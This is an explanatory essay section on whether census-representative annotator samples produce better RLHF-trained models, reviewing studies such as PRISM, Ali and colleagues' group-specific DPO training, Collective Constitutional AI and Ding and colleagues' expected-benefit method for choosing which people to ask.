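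With separate results, a developer can calculate how much extra weight would change the decision. In the example with the 5% minority, B wins if everyone counts equally. For A to win, the minority would need more than 20% of the total weight, so each of its members would have to count more than 4.75 times as much as each person in the majority. If the developer published that figure, outsiders could argue about whether such a weight is fair without collecting the data again.

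## Does a more representative sample produce a better model?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a census-representative sample produces a better model than a convenience pool. The closest studies show that changing who provides the preference data can change the model, but they give much weaker evidence that matching those people to a census improves it.

### What a decisive test needs

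In a controlled test, a developer would ask people from a convenience pool and from a census-representative sample to compare the same responses to the same prompts, under the same instructions. The developer would then train one copy of the same starting model on each set of judgements, with identical settings, so that only the composition of the sample differed.

The budget should also be the same, whether measured in judgements or in money. If both groups make 10,000 judgements, the test isolates the effect of composition. But if a representative judgement costs twice as much, a developer with a fixed amount of money is choosing between 10,000 convenience judgements and 5,000 representative ones. Extra judgements reduce chance error, so the representative sample could produce the better model when the number of judgements is equal but not when the spending is.

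A new probability sample of people should then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. If Prolific participants both supplied the training data and judged the result, any taste peculiar to people who take online surveys would count in the model's favour. The researchers should also report results for each group, since the average can rise while results get worse for a minority, and repeat the test with fresh samples, because one pair of models could differ by chance.

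The number of judgements needed depends on how far the true win rate is from 50%. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need roughly:

judgements = (1.4 / d)²

Here d is the distance from 50%, written as a fraction. Suppose changing the sample affects the answers to only one prompt in ten, and the public prefers the representative model's answers to those prompts 53% of the time. The overall win rate is then 50.3%, and detecting it would take about 218,000 independent judgements. If the researchers first found the prompts on which the models differ and used only those, about 2,200 judgements would be enough.

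What counts as a better model depends on why the developer uses annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three views of their role. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, worries about representation are misplaced. If they supply evidence the designers could not get themselves, a more representative sample should produce a model that suits the public better, which a blind comparison can test. If they have some authority over how the model behaves, representation contributes directly to fairness. A representative sample could then be worth paying for even if nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one trained on a less representative sample.

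Two studies from earlier sections fall well short of this standard. HUMAINE ranks finished models but doesn't train any. Community Alignment includes a training experiment, but GPT-4o replaced both the annotators and the judges.

### Small groups choosing a model for everyone

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes a similar ideal experiment, which would train models on feedback from, for example, 100 American men and measure how well those models suited American women. That was beyond the project's scope, so the paper simulates a simpler version in which random groups of participants choose one of 21 existing models for everyone. It then calculates how well the chosen model suits a wider population.

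Some groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. Others contained 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. Each group's choice was the model with the highest average rating from its members. The researchers measured welfare as the chosen model's average rating from the wider population, such as all the Americans in the sample or only the non-white ones.

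Larger representative groups chose better than smaller ones, which is unsurprising because each participant had rated only some of the models. In similar random draws from the whole dataset, a group of 10 included about six people who had rated any given model, and a group of 100 included about 63.

For the American sample as a whole, representative groups of 100 did better than all-male groups of the same size. All-white groups appeared to do better still, but they did worse than representative groups for non-white people. The British results were similar.

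It may seem odd that an unrepresentative group could choose better for the whole population. An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose 60% of the population is white and people rate two models as follows:

| | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 60 | 66.0 |
| Model Y | 66 | 65 | 65.6 |

Model X leads by 4 points among white people but by only 0.4 points overall. If chance typically moves a group's measured lead by 4 points, all-white groups will choose X 84% of the time and representative groups 54% of the time. All-white groups exaggerate X's lead, but X happens to be slightly better overall, so their choices are slightly better for the population on average. People who aren't white give the models chosen by all-white groups an average rating of 60.8, compared with 62.3 for those chosen by representative groups.

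PRISM's result could also be noise. The paper warns that its samples are too small to be representative on unmeasured traits, and that some of the differences could be artefacts.

In the American sample, participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it. They were usually choosing among four answers, so an average model would win about 25% of the time. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, a model that wins 45% of the time against three average rivals would beat any one of them about 71% of the time. The 45% figure is good evidence that tastes vary, but it does not mean that most people would prefer some other particular model.

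The simulation is not a decisive test, partly because the researchers drew each group from fewer than 300 Americans and then measured welfare among those same Americans. A representative group of 100, drawn with replacement, would contain about 80 different people, or roughly a third of the people whose welfare was measured. Its choice would therefore look better than it would if tested only on people outside the group.

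Participants also chose their own topics, so, as in HUMAINE, a group's choice of model could reflect what its members asked about rather than their tastes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. No one trained a model, so a group that wanted something none of the 21 models offered couldn't get it.

Different prompts also complicate the researchers' comparison with Chatbot Arena. Among 14 models in both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models, such as Zephyr-7B, did better. PRISM's participants were more diverse, but the researchers also steered them towards controversial subjects and told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask for more help with tasks such as coding. The change in ranking could come from any of these differences.

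### Training models on one group at a time

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test by training models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies, drawn from a pool of 1,761, on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

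The prompts all concerned gender, and some were hostile, including a demand to know why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. An uncensored model wrote the replies, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The sample was not census-representative, since 73% of participants were 40 or younger and only 4% were over 60.

The abstract states that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. This is a difference in odds, which makes it sound larger than it is. If half of women called a reply toxic, the same odds ratio would mean that about 45% of men did. Conservatives' odds of rating a reply as emotionally aware were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than white participants'. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but the detailed results show that this figure belongs to a different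 quality, sensitivity.)

The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven small open models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. The table converts all results to points out of 100.

| Groups compared | Quality | Largest gap in ratings implied by the odds | Gap between the trained models |
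|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 5 | 3.5 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 6 | 4.9 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 9 | 4.6 |

The models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. The models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on white participants' ratings each scored higher for emotional awareness than their counterparts. All three gaps were statistically significant, though the paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for them, ranging from 3.4 to 5.0 points. This is direct evidence that a model can pick up differences between the groups whose ratings it is trained on.

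Other decisions mattered more. In separate experiments, Ali and colleagues trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings but varied how they combined the ratings when people disagreed about a reply.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the most common rating | 15.8 |
| Take one person's rating | 14.6 |
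| Keep only unanimous replies | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the most common one, a difference of 8.4 points. Using a five-point scale reduced it 22% more than using a two-point scale, a difference of 4.4 points. Both differences are larger than the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the benefit comes from throwing away less data. Averaging hides disagreement but uses everyone's rating, and it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so keeping only the unanimous ones would discard most of the data. Each reply had only about three raters, who could easily give three different ratings on a five-point scale, and the researchers broke such ties at random.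 Taking the most common rating would then often mean taking one person's rating, which would explain why those two methods performed so similarly.

### Is a less toxic model a better one?

These results do not favour a representative sample if the goal is lower toxicity. The models trained only on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained only on men's, so adding men to an all-female pool would presumably increase toxicity. By this measure, a developer should recruit the people most likely to rate text as toxic, whatever their share of the population.

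Toxicity scores also don't measure whether an answer is useful. A model that politely declined every request would get an excellent score, although people dislike unnecessary refusals. Participants rated the original replies for helpfulness, but the researchers did not test whether the trained models were helpful.

Black participants were more likely than white participants to call a reply emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings got lower emotional awareness scores from GPT-4o-mini, possibly because Black participants valued replies that GPT-4o-mini scores low. If so, those models might suit Black users better than the scores suggest. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this does not show whether Black users would agree.

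A fairer test would have new participants from every group compare the models' answers. If Black and white participants each preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings, both groups would have benefited from having their ratings included. If everyone preferred the same model, it would be the better choice regardless of its toxicity score.

The results may not carry over to leading models either. The seven models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before the extra training, two of them scored about 24% and 25% on a general-knowledge test, no better than guessing among its four options.

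### How much would a better mix change?

Ali and colleagues compared extremes, such as all-female and all-male feedback. A developer who replaces a convenience pool with a representative sample usually makes a much smaller change. If a model's score changes in proportion to the mix of people who train it, then:

change in score = change in a group's share × gap between models trained on each group alone

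Changing a pool from 60% to 50% male would reduce toxicity by 0.35 points, a tenth of the 3.5-point gap between the all-male and all-female models. That reduction is less than a twentieth of the gain from keeping every rating instead of only the most common one.

| Correction to the pool | Calculation | Expected change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% male to 50% male | 0.10 × 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 15 points fewer Black annotators, with white annotators in their place | 0.15 × 4.6 | 0.7 |
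| 30 points fewer liberals, with conservatives in their place | 0.30 × 4.9 | 1.5 |

The second row is based on the overrepresentation of Black people among LaMDA's safety raters, and the third is hypothetical. Replacing Black annotators with white ones would raise the score for emotional awareness, while replacing liberals with conservatives would lower it. Neither change would show whether the model suited the public better. If the sample were corrected for several traits at once, their effects could add up or partly cancel.

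Ali and colleagues did not train models on different mixtures of the same groups, so nobody has checked whether the effect is proportional to the change in the mix. It might not be, because when raters are closely divided, a small shift in the pool can switch the answer a model gives to everyone. A better mix might then make a large difference on a few prompts and none on most. An average score would hide those few prompts, so a decisive test should concentrate on them.

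### Public principles instead of comparisons

*Collective Constitutional AI* tests a different way for the public to influence a model. Anthropic and its partners recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's adult population, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the results into a "public constitution", then trained one model on it and another on the constitution Anthropic had written.

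According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)*, the public model performed as well as Anthropic's version or better. This is encouraging for developers who fear that public input will make a model less capable. It does not show that a representative sample was responsible, because the two constitutions differed in many ways, including who wrote them (members of the public or company staff), how many people took part (a thousand or a small team), and how the principles were worded.

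The study lacked a control model based on a third constitution, written through the same process by 1,000 people from a convenience pool. If this model had performed as well as the one based on the representative sample's constitution, the benefit would have come from consulting many people, whereas a public preference for the representative sample's model would have shown that matching participants to the population mattered.

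*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern the model. Under such a rule, the composition of the sample changes the outcome only for principles with close votes. If an unrepresentative pool shifted measured support by 6 points, a principle with 85% support would still pass, but one with 52% could fail. To see how much the sample mattered, researchers could reweight the votes to resemble a typical convenience pool and count how many outcomes changed.

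OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey led to changes in the Model Spec, but it also lacked a comparison with rankings from OpenAI's usual annotators, who might have suggested the same changes. OpenAI instead compared the participants' rankings with the existing Model Spec. The participants came from 19 countries, so they do not match any one national census.

Revising the document is only the first step towards changing the model. To measure the survey's effect, OpenAI would have to train one model with the old wording and one with the new, keep everything else the same, and ask the public to compare the two models' answers. Some revisions might make no visible difference because they only clarify what the model already did.

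### Asking the people whom AI predicts worst

Developers increasingly use AI models to predict people's preferences, so they need human judgements mainly where those predictions are wrong. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing people by the expected benefit of asking them instead of by their group's share of the population.

Their method starts with a set of personas, profiles that each describe one person. A small AI model predicts which of two answers each persona would prefer on each prompt. Three larger models make their own predictions, and the method uses their average to estimate where the small model is likely to be wrong:

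expected error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Here p is the small model's probability that the persona prefers the first answer, and q is the larger models' average. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the expected error is 0.41. If both are 0.6, the expected error is 0.24. The method would ask about the first case, although the small model is more confident about it.

Two further considerations affect the order of the questions. A developer can give extra weight to a chosen group, such as the users whom a product is meant to serve. The method can also favour people whose preferences the data currently describe poorly. The priority of each question is approximately:

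priority = expected error × group weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for that person. The parameter ρ sets how strongly the method prioritises people with low accuracy. When ρ is 1, a person's current accuracy does not affect their priority. When ρ is −5, someone with an accuracy of 0.77 gets about 58% more priority than someone with 0.87.

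The researchers tested the method on datasets of personas with synthetic preferences. They revealed the recorded preference for 20% of the comparisons and used the small model's predictions for the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting labels, out of 100, for the African personas. The priority group was a random 10% of the personas and received double weight in the last row.

| How the method chose the 20% | All personas | Worst-described 10% | Priority group |
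|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded preferences used | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By expected benefit, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By expected benefit, double weight, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Random choice is the closest option here to proportional sampling, because every persona gets the same number of questions on average. Choosing by expected benefit worked better than random choice for all three sets of personas. Giving the priority group extra weight raised that group's accuracy by another 4 points, with little loss of accuracy for the others.

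Ding and colleagues then trained models on these labels with DPO and tested how well the models predicted preferences on new comparisons. With the settings in the last row, training on 20% of the recorded preferences produced 75–86% of the improvement expected from the full set, compared with 50–59% for the best rival method. The advantage was small in absolute terms, at 0.3 to 0.5 points of average accuracy.

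Decisions about which people to favour made even less difference after training. When the researchers varied the group weight and ρ in two of the regions, each measure of accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points for the personas used in training. Choosing questions by expected benefit, which targets the small model's mistakes, mattered more in this experiment. It gained at least 0.37 points over choosing questions at random.

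The study also included a small human evaluation, in which 13 raters ranked four models' answers in 96 cases. The model trained on questions chosen by expected benefit came first 27% of the time, compared with 15% for the model trained on randomly chosen questions and 38% for the model trained on every recorded preference. The raters judged whether an answer suited a described persona, not whether they liked it themselves, so the rankings do not show which model the public would prefer.

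This method could be combined with a census-representative sample. Every comparison stays in the training data, with either a human label or a predicted one, so asking one person more questions does not give that person more weight. A developer could match the people in the dataset to the census and use expected benefit only to decide which of their judgements to pay for. But the method depends on the larger models correctly identifying where the small one fails. If all the models mispredict older people's judgements in the same way, the expected error will look small, and the developer will not ask the older people who could have corrected the predictions.
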